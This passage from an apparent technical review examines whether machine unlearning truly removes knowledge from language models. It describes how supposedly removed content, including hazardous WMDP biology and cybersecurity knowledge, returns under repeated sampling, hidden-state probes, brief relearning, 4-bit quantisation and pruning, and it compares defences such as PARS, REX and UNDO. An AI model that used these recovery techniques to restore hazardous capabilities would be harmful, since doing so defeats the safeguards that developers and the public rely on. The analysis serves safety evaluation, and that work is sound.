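| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |

The retrained model in the last row never saw the answers, yet for 62 per cent of the questions at least one of its 128 attempts counted as correct. A question in the news test shows how this can happen. It asks for the new number of a Polish bus route to Hel that used to be 666. The retrained model gave the correct answer, 669, at least once in 64 attempts, presumably by guessing. Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that existing methods create only an illusion of forgetting is therefore too strong.

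At 128 samples, gradient difference had closed only about a fifth of the gap in leakage between the original model and the retrained one, and NPO about half. BLUR-NPO leaked less than the retrained model did. RULE, the researchers' own method, repeatedly samples answers from the model during unlearning and adds the most revealing ones to the forget set. Its score of 0.041 is excellent for a developer who never wants the model to give the answer, but it is below the retrained model's score, which is the target if unlearning is meant to match retraining.

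The results also depend on the sampling settings. When the model could choose only from the few most probable tokens, leakage on TOFU hardly increased with the number of samples. A company can enforce such a setting while it controls access to its model, but not after it releases the weights.

### Reading the hidden states

Someone with the weights can also look for an answer that the model never gives. The last step in a language model multiplies the hidden state *R* by a matrix *W* to get a score for each token, then converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same result as 7, 6 and 5. If moving *R* in some direction *v* raises all the scores equally, the network can hold information along *v* that has no effect on its output.

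In their September 2026 study, Reisizadeh and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let *S* be the sensitive fact, *Z* the output token and *C* the preceding text, and let *I* measure how much one quantity reveals about another. Under certain assumptions about noise,

*I*(*S*; *Z* | *C*) ≤ ε² · Var(μ) and *I*(*S*; *R*) ≥ ½ log(1 + *N*(μ)/τ²).

Here μ is the average position of the hidden state along *v* for each possible fact. Var(μ) and *N*(μ) measure how widely these positions spread, τ² is the amount of noise, and ε is how far a move along *v* departs from raising all scores equally. If ε is zero, the output reveals nothing about the fact, however much information about it the hidden state contains. This proves that a model can hide knowledge in this way, but only experiments can show whether unlearning algorithms produce such models.

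The researchers left the unlearned model unchanged and trained a replacement for *W*, called a probe, at each layer. They trained the probes on 80 per cent of the forget-set questions and tested them on the other 20 per cent. One question in the news test asked when the presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning with NPO, the model wrongly answered 2004, but a probe three layers before the end gave the correct year, 2005. On the news questions, probes near the end of the network did better than the model's own answers for every existing unlearning method the researchers tried.

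RMU's results depended on the type of probe. It did well when Li and colleagues tested it with simple probes that only choose among the multiple-choice options. With probes that write out answers, RMU leaked more than NPO on WMDP's biology questions, even though its multiple-choice accuracy was lower (31.2 per cent, against 42.5 for NPO).

These results are good evidence that the network contains more than its output shows. They are weaker evidence of how much the original training left behind, because the study did not train probes on a retrained model. A probe trained on 80 per cent of the questions might predict the remaining answers well from any competent model's hidden states. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that hidden states should be compared with those of a set of retrained models, since comparing them with the original model's shows only that something changed.

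### Relearning

A little further training can reverse the effects of unlearning even if the text is only loosely related to what the developer removed, as Hu, Fu and colleagues showed in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*. (Rounding the weights can also bring removed content back, with no training at all.)

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) classifies unlearning outcomes by whether the forgetting is reversible and whether it also damages other knowledge. The researchers trained Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, to forget scientific abstracts and computer code in 100 successive requests. Gradient ascent cut accuracy from 78.9 to 9.1 per cent on the forget set and from 65.5 to 6.2 per cent on the retain set. After brief training on the forget set, accuracy rose back to 80.0 and 65.0 per cent respectively.

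The recovery on the forget set could partly reflect new learning, since the model had just trained on that material and ended up slightly better than it started. The recovery on the retain set is harder to explain that way, because the extra training did not include it. Most of that knowledge must have survived in the weights while the model was failing almost every test.

With larger updates, gradient ascent reduced both accuracies to zero, and relearning brought back only about 2 per cent because the updates had wrecked the model. Xu and colleagues measured how far the hidden states had moved along their two main directions of variation. The average distance was about 133 in the wrecked model and 11.5 in the one that recovered, although the two had almost the same accuracy before relearning.

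The researchers found one apparent case of lasting, targeted removal, using a method that changes only selected weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9 to 27.8 per cent and rose to only 31.5 after training on unrelated data, while accuracy on the retain set fell from 65.5 to 51.4. This test was easier to pass than the main experiments, in which retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

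### Does fast relearning show that the knowledge was never removed?

Fast relearning does not prove that a model still held the knowledge. A model with broad knowledge of chemistry will learn a reaction new to both faster than a model with none. The relearning text may also contain the answers, or restore the model's ability to respond to a certain kind of question. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that text with a similar sentence structure led to more recovery than text on the same topic, so the speed of recovery does not simply measure how many facts remain.

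A fair test compares the unlearned model with a reference model retrained without the removed data, after giving both the same extra training. Suppose the unlearned model's accuracy rises from 30 to 60 per cent and the retrained model's from 30 to 55. Only the 5-point difference would then be evidence of something left over from the removed data. If the retrained model rose to only 32 per cent, the evidence would be much stronger.

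*UNO* (2025) made this comparison for image generators. After relearning, all the unlearned models produced fewer images of the forgotten kind than the retrained model did on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but more on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. An unlearned model can therefore differ from a model that never had the knowledge by resisting relearning more, as well as by recovering faster.

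The language-model results from Xu and colleagues have no such control. Retraining a model on some of the unlearned facts and testing it on the others can also help narrow down the explanation. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this design, from earlier work by Deeb and Roger, in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They unlearned a set of facts in Llama-3.1-8B, retrained the model on 80 per cent of them, and measured its accuracy on the remaining 20 per cent, chosen to share as little information as possible with the others.

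| Facts | Original | After RMU | After relearning other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| WMDP, biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| Dates of 20th-century events | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% |

The results for dates are the most informative, because learning the year of one event helps very little in predicting the year of another. A model that had really lost the dates should have stayed near 33 per cent, but the unlearned model regained almost all of them. This is strong evidence that RMU mostly suppressed the dates rather than erasing them, though a retrained model would still be a useful control, for example to show how much of the gain comes from getting used to the question format again.

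Slow relearning does not prove removal either. Ataee and Triantafillou gave their WMDP models the same limited relearning, and the RMU model regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the forget set. Models treated with gradient ascent or gradient difference regained about one point at most, but their general abilities had collapsed. A relearning test therefore needs a check that the model still works on other subjects.

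### Why relearning is fast

Xiao and colleagues looked for the cause in the geometry of the hidden states. Across many texts, hidden states vary widely in a few directions and only slightly in thousands of others. The researchers found that gradient ascent moves hidden states mostly in the high-variance directions, which many texts share. Relearning then reverses the movement in those directions first, often by more than 90 per cent.

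A simplified, linear model of training gives the same pattern. If σ² is the variance in a given direction and *T* is the number of relearning steps, the fraction of the change that relearning undoes is approximately

1 − exp(−*c*σ²*T*),

where *c* is a constant. When *c*σ²*T* is 3, relearning undoes 95 per cent of the change. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same training undoes only 3 per cent. Real networks are not linear, but the formula does suggest a remedy, which is to make the changes in the low-variance directions.

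### Methods that resist recovery and what they cost

Xiao and colleagues tried this remedy, which they call Minor Component Unlearning, by removing the high-variance directions from the hidden states before computing the unlearning loss. It helped little on its own. With RMU on the cybersecurity questions, accuracy after relearning fell only from 54.6 to 53.9 per cent, and the MMLU score dropped from 52.8 to 49.3. It worked much better combined with two existing techniques, one that pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values and one that filters high-variance directions out of each update. Accuracy after relearning was 37.2 per cent with those two alone and 31.6 per cent with the new method added, with an MMLU score of 64.7 against 65.1 for the original model. On the dates, adding the method lowered accuracy after relearning from 39.4 to 30.9 per cent.

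This is a large improvement with little loss of general knowledge. The researchers did not test whether the model also resists adversarial prompts or rounding of its weights, so a developer would have to check both. Distilling the unlearned model into a new network may also make the unlearning more robust.

Reisizadeh and colleagues went after the hidden states directly with a method called Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS). The algorithm trains probes to extract the forget set from several layers, then adjusts the model so that the probes fail, and repeats. It minimises

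Forget loss + α · Retain loss − (β/*m*) · Probe loss,

where the probe loss is the total over *m* layers for the best probes it can find, and α and β set the balance. The minus sign rewards the model when even good probes do badly.

| MUSE news articles | Copying after relearning | Facts after relearning | leak@64 | Facts kept from the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 41.5 | 50.1 | 90.9 | 41.8 |
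| SAM, a method designed to resist relearning | 41.3 | 50.1 | 83.3 | 42.6 |
| PARS | 26.8 | 45.3 | 80.6 | 41.7 |

PARS clearly reduced how much copied text returned, but its effect on facts was modest, and an answer still leaked in most sets of 64 samples. On TOFU, it did no better than NPO after relearning. It added about two hours to training runs that otherwise took one or two hours, and needed an estimated 15 to 50 per cent more memory. The original model scored 55.2 in the last column, so all three methods also removed a good deal of knowledge the model should have kept.

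One of PARS's apparent successes on TOFU may be a problem. The researchers used a score that is high when a text looks familiar to the model. The original model scored −1.8, the other methods scored between −3 and −7, and PARS scored −104.6. The researchers count the lowest score as the best, but under MUSE's privacy criterion, an abnormally strong reaction to a text is also a failure. Nobody can say how far PARS overshot without a retrained model's score, but Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* that unlearning can leave detectable traces in a model's outputs and hidden states.

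## What pruning and quantisation remove and what they bring back

Pruning or quantising an unlearned model changes its weights again, so test results from the uncompressed model may not hold for the compressed one. Some researchers have also tried to remove knowledge by pruning.

### Pruning to save computation and pruning to remove something

To prune a model, a developer first scores every weight, neuron (a single computing unit) or layer by how much it matters. The simplest score for a weight is its absolute value, since a weight close to zero has little effect on the output. The developer then deletes the lowest-scoring parts, usually by setting them to zero, and trains the model a little more to repair the damage.

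To remove unwanted knowledge by pruning, a developer scores each part of the model by how much it contributes to that knowledge, then deletes the parts with the highest scores. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) describes two such methods from 2023. DEPN selects neurons by a gradient-based measure of their role in producing private information, and Selective Pruning ranks neurons by their relative importance. Ordinary pruning instead deletes whatever the model uses least, so there is no particular reason to expect it to remove unwanted knowledge.

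### Pruned concepts that return

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), Lo, Cohen and Barez ran an early test of whether pruned knowledge returns. They trained small language models to find names of people, places and organisations in text. They then ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, deleted the top half, and retrained the models on the same task. The table shows the models' scores for recognising names of all kinds, where 1 is perfect.

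| Model and neurons deleted | Before | After pruning | After 2 passes through the data | After 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly everything when it was pruned and regained almost all of it after two passes of retraining. Before pruning, the last layer had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to place names. After retraining, the largest share was two layers earlier. The neurons that took over the concept had often responded to something similar before. One had responded most to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian", and after retraining it also responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian".

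The DistilGPT2 results are less clear. Deleting random neurons did much more damage than deleting the supposed place-name neurons, so the ranking may not have found the neurons that mattered most in that model. The retraining data also contained thousands of labelled place names, so the experiment shows that a pruned model can easily relearn a concept from examples, but not that any knowledge of place names survived the pruning. Retraining on data without the concept might give a different result. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, damaged a model's weights and repaired them by training on the outputs of an unlearned model, which made the removed capability harder to relearn.

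### Putting knowledge where it can be cut out

Targeted pruning can only work well if the unwanted knowledge sits in parts of the model that do little else. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tried four methods for locating knowledge in the weights or internal features of finished models. None clearly did better than untargeted edits or edits at random places. They also used RMU, which pushes hidden states towards noise, on a single layer of an 8-billion-parameter model to remove its ability to program in Perl. Five runs reached the removal target without too much damage to other skills, but in all five, training on just eight examples restored at least half of the lost ability.

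Other researchers concentrate the unwanted knowledge in particular weights before removing it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) does this during the original training by letting text labelled as unwanted update only a designated set of weights, which the developer later deletes. Unlabelled text on the same subject also updated mainly those weights, so the labels need not be complete. Like sharding, this method cannot be used on model A, which has already been trained.

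Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, adapted the idea to models that have already been trained. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many parallel sub-networks (experts) and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The developer:

1. finds the experts that process hazardous text much more often than general text, copies them, and weakens the originals;
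2. trains on both kinds of text, letting hazardous text change only the copies and general text change only the original experts, while the router learns to send each kind to the right place;
3. deletes the copies, then applies a light round of RMU to what is left.

On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the copies lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions by 48.4 percentage points and changed the MMLU score by less than 3. After the clean-up, 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy from 32.4 to 42.8 per cent. A model treated only with RMU rose from 44.1 to 78.3 per cent, close to the original model's 83.2.

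This is the most promising result for removal by cutting, but the comparison favours REX because its procedure reattaches the copies during fine-tuning to absorb hazardous knowledge, then deletes them again before release. Someone who downloads the released model and fine-tunes it would not have the copies, and might recover more of the knowledge. REX also needs RMU at the end, which shows that deleting the copies doesn't remove all the hazardous knowledge.

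### How rounding can cancel unlearning

Quantisation stores each weight as one of a small number of evenly spaced values, at least in its simplest form. For a block of weights stored with *N* bits each,

*Q*(*w*) = Δ · round(*w*/Δ), with Δ = max|*w*| / 2^(*N*−1),

where Δ is the distance between neighbouring values. If the largest weight in the block is 0.8, four bits give a spacing of 0.1. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Both round to 0.5, so the update disappears. With eight bits the spacing is 0.00625, and the two weights become about 0.519 and 0.538. Most of the update survives.

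Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested how quantisation affects unlearned models in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (ICLR 2025). They used gradient ascent and NPO to make models unlearn MUSE's news articles and Harry Potter books. When these methods included a term to protect other knowledge, the models retained on average 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After 4-bit quantisation, they retained 83 per cent. The table shows how much the models' continuations of passages from the books overlapped with the real text, for one version of gradient ascent.

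| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Unlearned | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | Not reported | 13.6 |

When rounded to four bits, the unlearned model copied 89 per cent as much text from the books as the original did at the same precision. This is better evidence of suppression than fast relearning, because rounding adds no information about the books. The test also had a control that many relearning tests lack, a retrained model that copied no more after the same rounding than before. The text in the unlearned model must therefore have been left over from its training.

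RMU failed similarly, with copying rising from 14.2 to 50.5. Its score for knowledge it was meant to keep also rose, from 0 to 41.8, so the rounding undid much of the damage along with the forgetting. Gradient ascent with no protective term still scored zero for copying at four bits, but it had also lost all the knowledge it was meant to keep.

### Why small updates sometimes survive

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to developers using small updates to avoid harming the model, which coarse rounding then erases. *QUAIL* (2026) supports this explanation, reporting that more than 99.9 per cent of weights round to the same 4-bit value before and after standard unlearning.

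But the example follows only one weight. If the same update had moved a weight from 0.54 to 0.56, the rounded value would have jumped from 0.5 to 0.6, five times the original change. If a developer adds 0.02 to many weights spread evenly between the rounding points, about one in five will cross a boundary and move by 0.1, so the average change is still 0.02. Even if very few weights change after rounding, they may therefore preserve much of the update's effect.

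Yuan and Yuan (2026) make this argument in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* and trace much of the problem to the training software. Several popular unlearning programs, including the one that Zhang and colleagues used, store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16 and round them to the nearest available number after every training step. Near 0.52, neighbouring numbers in this format are about 0.004 apart. Rounding therefore erases an update of 0.00001, and even a thousand such updates in a row leave the weight unchanged, because the program rounds after each one. The format has much finer spacing near zero, so updates this small can change only very small weights.

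In the programs tested at standard settings, usually 83 to 95 per cent of the weights never changed. The changes were concentrated in weights with an absolute value below about 0.004. Some 4-bit formats round nearly all of these weights to zero or to one of the values next to zero, and pruning by size deletes them first, so compression removes the weights that hold the unlearning.

To check this, Yuan and Yuan changed only how the program rounds weights when it saves them. They rounded up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result right on average, so small updates can add up. On MUSE's news articles, the copying score after one kind of 4-bit quantisation was 30.2 with ordinary rounding and 0.09 with random rounding. Both models had been pushed well past the retrained reference, so the contrast looks clearer than it is. When training stopped earlier, at a more reasonable point,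 quantisation raised copying from 9.1 to 34.0 with ordinary rounding and from 10.8 to 12.8 with random rounding.

Because the experiment changed only one step of the procedure, it is strong evidence that frozen weights caused most of the return in this case, though they don't fully explain it. Larger updates also reduced the return even when nearly all the changes stayed in small weights, and a cruder form of 4-bit rounding brought some text back with either version of the program. Quantisation mostly brought back wording, and the score for facts hardly moved (49.4 before and 48.4 after). On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, quantisation caused no serious return.

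### Unlearning that holds up after rounding

Zhang and colleagues proposed a fix called SURE, which makes larger updates but only to the parts of the network most involved in the forget set. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that unlearning leaves the model's weights in a narrow region where it forgets, and that rounding pushes them out. Their method rounds the most sensitive weights during training, so that the model learns to forget despite the rounding, and updates only selected layers. The table compares results on the news articles after 4-bit quantisation.

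| Model, all at 4 bits | Copying | Facts from the forget set | Facts kept from the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.2 | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| NPO | 33.2 | 51.4 | 48.2 |
| NPO with SURE | 21.1 | 35.9 | 32.0 |
| NPO with the method of Wang and colleagues | 21.8 | 34.3 | 37.2 |
| Retrained | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |

Quantisation makes a model unlearned with plain NPO almost indistinguishable from the original model. Both fixes bring the model close to the retrained one on the forget set, but it loses a good deal of knowledge that it should have kept. Random rounding lets the unlearning algorithm change far more weights, so a developer who keeps the old settings can easily remove too much.

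Some newer unlearning methods still work after four-bit quantisation. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a copying score of only 5.8 on the news articles after quantisation, and *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent return of knowledge on MUSE or WMDP, though the model became somewhat less useful. The return of removed content is therefore a common but avoidable failure, and developers need to test for it.

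### Testing the version that people will use

A developer who compresses a model after unlearning has to repeat the removal tests on the compressed model. Even saving a model in a lower-precision format can change the result. Proud and Fram trained a model in a 32-bit format and saved copies in 16 bits, as developers commonly do for release. They measured forgetting by the drop in the probability of correct Perl programs. With two unlearning methods, this drop was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copies than in the model in training.

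Rounding can also make a removal look more durable in a relearning test than it is. When Proud and Fram used very small updates to teach an unlearned model Perl again, about 82 per cent of the recovery disappeared in the 16-bit version. With larger updates almost all the recovery survived, so an attacker could easily avoid this loss. Proud and Fram propose judging a model by its worst result across a range of attacks and question formats, always in the precision that people will use.

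A company that runs the model on its own computers can test the one version it serves. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can compress them however they like. Yuan and Yuan quantised one unlearned model to four bits with the same algorithm at different settings. The copying score rose by 2.1 points when each group of 128 weights had its own scale, and by 10.1 points when each whole row did. This was a single model, but it shows that passing a test in one 4-bit format does not guarantee passing in another.

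Model C is a pruned version of B, and pruning can bring content back in the same way. Yuan and Yuan used NPO to make Google's 2026 model Gemma-4-E4B forget facts about TOFU's invented authors. The average probability of the correct answers fell from 62.1 to 47.5 per cent, and deleting the smallest 20 per cent of weights raised it to 60.1 per cent. When they used random rounding during unlearning, the probability was 6.2 per cent before pruning and 6.5 per cent after.

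C could therefore have more of the dangerous skill than B, even though it has fewer weights and nobody has trained it on anything new. *Erase or Hide* (2025) also found that common unlearning methods can create neurons that hide knowledge without erasing it, and pruning might bring some of that knowledge back by deleting those neurons. If the developer then repairs C with more training, the lawful documents that teach parts of the skill could help restore it.

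The developer should test C after the repair, and again after any quantisation, alongside a version of A compressed in the same way. A retrained model compressed in the same way would be a better reference, if the developer could afford one. If C reproduces an unlawful passage that B would not, and the repair data did not contain it, then B almost certainly still contained the passage. If C reproduces no unlawful passages, the pruning may have destroyed what was left, or B's suppression may have survived the pruning.

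## Distilling an unlearned model into a new network

Unlearning, pruning and quantisation all keep much of the old model's weights, and suppressed knowledge can survive in them. If a developer distils B into a randomly initialised network, only B's outputs reach the new model. Lee and colleagues tested whether this brings suppression closer to erasure. They first asked whether unlearning would last without a new network if its effect on the outputs were perfect.

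### Same outputs, different starting weights

Lee and colleagues trained a language model with about 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, treating Korean as the unwanted capability. They trained a second model of the same design on the English alone. If the bilingual model perfectly unlearned Korean, its outputs would match those of the English-only model. They produced this match by distillation, training the bilingual model, as the student, on the outputs of the English-only model, the teacher. For comparison, they trained another student from random weights on the same teacher's outputs.

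Both students trained on text in both languages. At each token, training minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ *p*ᵢ · log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the teacher's probability for token *i*, *q*ᵢ is the student's, and the sum runs over every token that could come next. Suppose there were only two possible tokens. If the teacher gave them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the student gave them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence would be about 0.15. It is zero only if the two agree exactly. For both students it fell almost to zero, so the bilingual model now predicted Korean about as badly as a model that had never learned it.

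Lee and colleagues then trained the teacher and both students on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens. They tried ten learning rates, which set the size of each change to the weights, and recorded the best result an attacker could have achieved. The formerly bilingual student learned Korean much faster than the other two models, while the student that started from random weights learned it at close to the teacher's speed. The pattern was the same in 300-million-parameter models where addition and subtraction were the wanted skills and multiplication and division the unwanted ones.

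The two students had the same design, teacher and distillation text, and they ended up with nearly the same outputs. The teacher had never learned Korean, so its outputs could not have taught the language to either student. The first student must have relearned Korean quickly because of something in its starting weights. A model's outputs can therefore be very close to the retraining standard while its weights are still far from it.

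Knowledge of Korean may not explain all of the advantage. The formerly bilingual student had more training in total, which might help it learn any new language quickly. Testing all three models on a third language would show how much of the advantage was specific to Korean.

In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) found that small networks that recognise handwritten digits also keep traces of their training history after their accuracy converges. Mutlu started pairs of networks from identical weights and trained one on the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other in the opposite order. Both then trained on the same mixture of all ten digits. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97 per cent accuracy and differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Their internal representations still differed by 0.139 on average, on a scale where 0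 means perfect agreement. In five longer runs, the difference was 0.190 after 50,000 steps on the shared data.

This is weaker evidence than the Korean experiment. The paired networks still gave different answers on about 3 per cent of images, and simple classifiers trained on either network's internal representations identified the digits about equally well. The result shows that the order of training can have a lasting effect, but not that an unwanted skill survives.

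### Unlearning first, then distilling

A developer who already had a clean model to imitate would not need to unlearn anything. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the distillation with ordinary unlearned models as teachers. They applied gradient difference, entropy maximisation or RMU to the original models, then distilled each result into a new network with random weights. Each student trained on the same text as the original model for the same number of steps.

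Nobody had to label this text, because a well-unlearned teacher gives almost no useful information about the unwanted part. For example, entropy maximisation raised the average loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the roughly 12.45 that would come from guessing evenly among the 256,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary. The loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99.

With all three methods, in both language and arithmetic, the distilled student relearned more slowly than its teacher. In some cases it was nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data. But a model that relearns slowly can still recover much of the ability. Under the same attack, even the arithmetic model that had never trained on multiplication or division reached about 50 per cent accuracy on them.

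Lee and colleagues compare this to an algebra teacher who pretends not to know algebra and so teaches the pupils none. The new network learns only from the teacher's outputs, so if those outputs never show how to multiply, training does not push the network to develop the internal machinery for it.

The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic, where the student relearned more slowly than the unlearned model, but by a smaller margin than with the other methods. The table shows how accurate the teachers were before distillation.

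| Arithmetic model | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| After entropy maximisation | 80% | 1.3% |
| After RMU | 62% | 6.8% |

RMU had removed less of the unwanted skill than entropy maximisation and damaged the wanted skill more. Lee and colleagues suggest that distillation works less well with such a teacher. This is plausible, since a student that matches its teacher's outputs will also match the correct answers that remain in them. But RMU differs from entropy maximisation in other ways, so this one case is not enough to establish the cause.

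### What a teacher's outputs can give away

A capability can also pass to the student for reasons other than poor suppression. Lee and colleagues made a small model unlearn how to tell stories involving trees, using TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories, then distilled it into a new network. The student was still vulnerable to relearning, though they say a model trained on filtered stories would not have been. A possible reason is that Korean rarely comes up as a likely prediction in English text, whereas a tree could turn up in almost any story. The teacher's predictions for ordinary stories may therefore have carried information about the ones it was supposed to forget.

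The researchers saw a similar difference when they left the teacher unchanged and removed the unwanted material only from the distillation text, which worked for Korean but not for the stories. One of them illustrated the problem with a company that has data centres in two places, one of which is secret. The developer deletes every sentence that mentions the secret location but keeps a harmless sentence about the other data centre. When the teacher predicts the location in that sentence, it gives a high probability to both places, so the student learns both, even though the secret one appears nowhere in its text.

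*Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) studies an extreme case of this in a much simpler kind of model, where each output score is a weighted sum of the inputs. Each score gives the student an equation in which the teacher's weights are the unknowns. With enough equations, a student of the same design can solve for the weights and recover examples that the teacher memorised and the student never received. Even when the student could not recover the teacher completely, the scores sometimes carried a weak signal about those examples. This would be far harder with a large language model, but full probabilities still reveal more than generated text. If B still gives a removed fact a probability of 2 per cent, a student that matches B exactly will also give it 2 per cent.

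### Starting from damaged weights

Training a new network for as many steps as the old one saves labelling but not much computation. Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), in which the student starts as a damaged copy of the unlearned model. The developer changes every weight according to the formula

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × noise,

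where α sets how much of the old weight to take away, β sets the strength of the noise, and the noise is a random number. For an old weight of 0.8, with α at 0.6, β at 0.1 and noise of 0.5, the new weight is

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.32 + 0.03 = 0.35.

If α is 0, the weights don't change. If α and β are both 1, the student starts from random weights, as in the full method. The developer then distils the undamaged unlearned model into the damaged copy. In the main experiments, distillation continued until the copy had regained at least 95 per cent of its teacher's performance on the wanted tasks or had trained on all the original training text once.

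Increasing α slowed relearning but made the repair take longer, while β had much less effect. Lee and colleagues measured robustness on a scale where the unlearned model scores 0 and a model retrained on perfectly filtered data scores 1. Suppose relearning brought the unlearned model to 80 per cent accuracy at multiplication, the retrained model to 50 per cent and the UNDO model to 65 per cent. The UNDO model's robustness would be (65 − 80)/(50 − 80), or 0.5.

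At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as the retrained model and used 60 to 80 per cent of the computation that retraining took. Lee and colleagues needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data. In the language and arithmetic tests, UNDO also did better than two methods designed to resist relearning, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) and representation noising, which both deteriorated significantly after 500 relearning steps.

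In the online discussion, a commenter named Fabien, who also works on unlearning, called these results underwhelming. Reaching a robustness of 0.5 took around 30 per cent of the computation needed to train from scratch, when one might have hoped for nearly complete robustness at 1 per cent. Lee and colleagues replied that no such trade-off between computation and robustness existed before, and that AI companies may have more efficient ways to distil. Fabien later agreed that a run with little damage could be a useful trial before a full distillation.

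Fabien also questioned whether distilling an unlearned model differs much from filtering the data. If RMU makes a model produce noise on harmful text and behave normally otherwise, the model is in effect a filter. A developer could instead train a classifier on the same few labelled examples and use it to filter the rest of the data, so filtering might need just as few labels. The researchers replied that an unlearned teacher may also change its predictions on harmless text, as it would need to in the data centre example, but they had not run an experiment to settle the question.

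UNDO was less successful on a larger model. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, after unlearning the hazardous knowledge in WMDP. They set α to 0.25 and β to 0, which shrinks every weight by a quarter and adds no noise. The model resisted relearning better than it did after unlearning alone, but it scored 4.88 per cent lower on average on MMLU. Damaging the weights more made this drop much larger. Other methods designed to resist relearning had a similar trade-off.

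| α | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

The last score is no better than guessing, even though an α of 0.6 had worked well on the small models. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little repair. They distilled on 300 million tokens, which is 0.015 per cent of what Google used to train the model. At the same α, the small models had needed about 35 per cent of their original training text for language and 20 per cent for arithmetic. A company with the original data and enough computing power could probably do better, but the experiment does not show how much better.

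### Whether lasting removal needs new weights

*Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a personal account of the work by one of its co-authors, draws a more pessimistic conclusion about ordinary unlearning. It argues that a network has no separate module for each capability. The same weights support many behaviours, so removing one for good means rebuilding much of the structure they share, which takes a lot of compute. On this view, serious damage to the weights is necessary for robust removal but not sufficient, and it may be misguided to look for a robust method that needs little compute.

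The output-matching experiment supports part of this, since it shows that a model can keep a capability even when its outputs look perfect. But it tested only one way of changing the weights, and another might remove more. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports 50 unlearning runs on WMDP, each followed by the same relearning attack. The attack reversed only the forgetting that happened after the model's general performance had started to drop, even by as little as 0.1 per cent. This suggests that precise changes to the weights can last without damaging general performance.

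*RepSelect* (2026) tested another method that edits an existing model, using models of 8 to 16 billion parameters, much larger than any that Lee and colleagues used. The attacker trained each model for ten passes through relevant text separate from the test material, and the researchers recorded the worst result at any point. When the target was a harmful tendency concerning animal abuse, relearning completely reversed the effects of the competing methods, which had looked just as good as RepSelect before the attack. Xiao and colleagues' combined method also resisted relearning without requiring a new network.

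These results are evidence against the claim that robust removal must take nearly as much compute as retraining, but they do not refute it for every capability. A whole language is much more to remove than a set of hazardous facts, and it probably depends on more of the network.

A more recent method uses damage and repair to estimate what retraining would have produced. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, start with a model that learned the unwanted facts during fine-tuning. They make a temporary copy, move its weights part of the way back to their values before fine-tuning, and briefly retrain it on the retain set. The retain set restores what it can, so the remaining change should mostly reflect the forget set. If ρ is the fraction of the way back, the estimate for each token is

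target = current + (copy − current)/ρ,

where all three are log-probabilities. Suppose that ρ is ½ and a token's log-probability is −0.5 in the current model and −1.5 in the copy. The target is −2.5, which means that its probability should fall from about 61 to 8 per cent. The program trains the model towards these targets, discards the copy and repeats the process.

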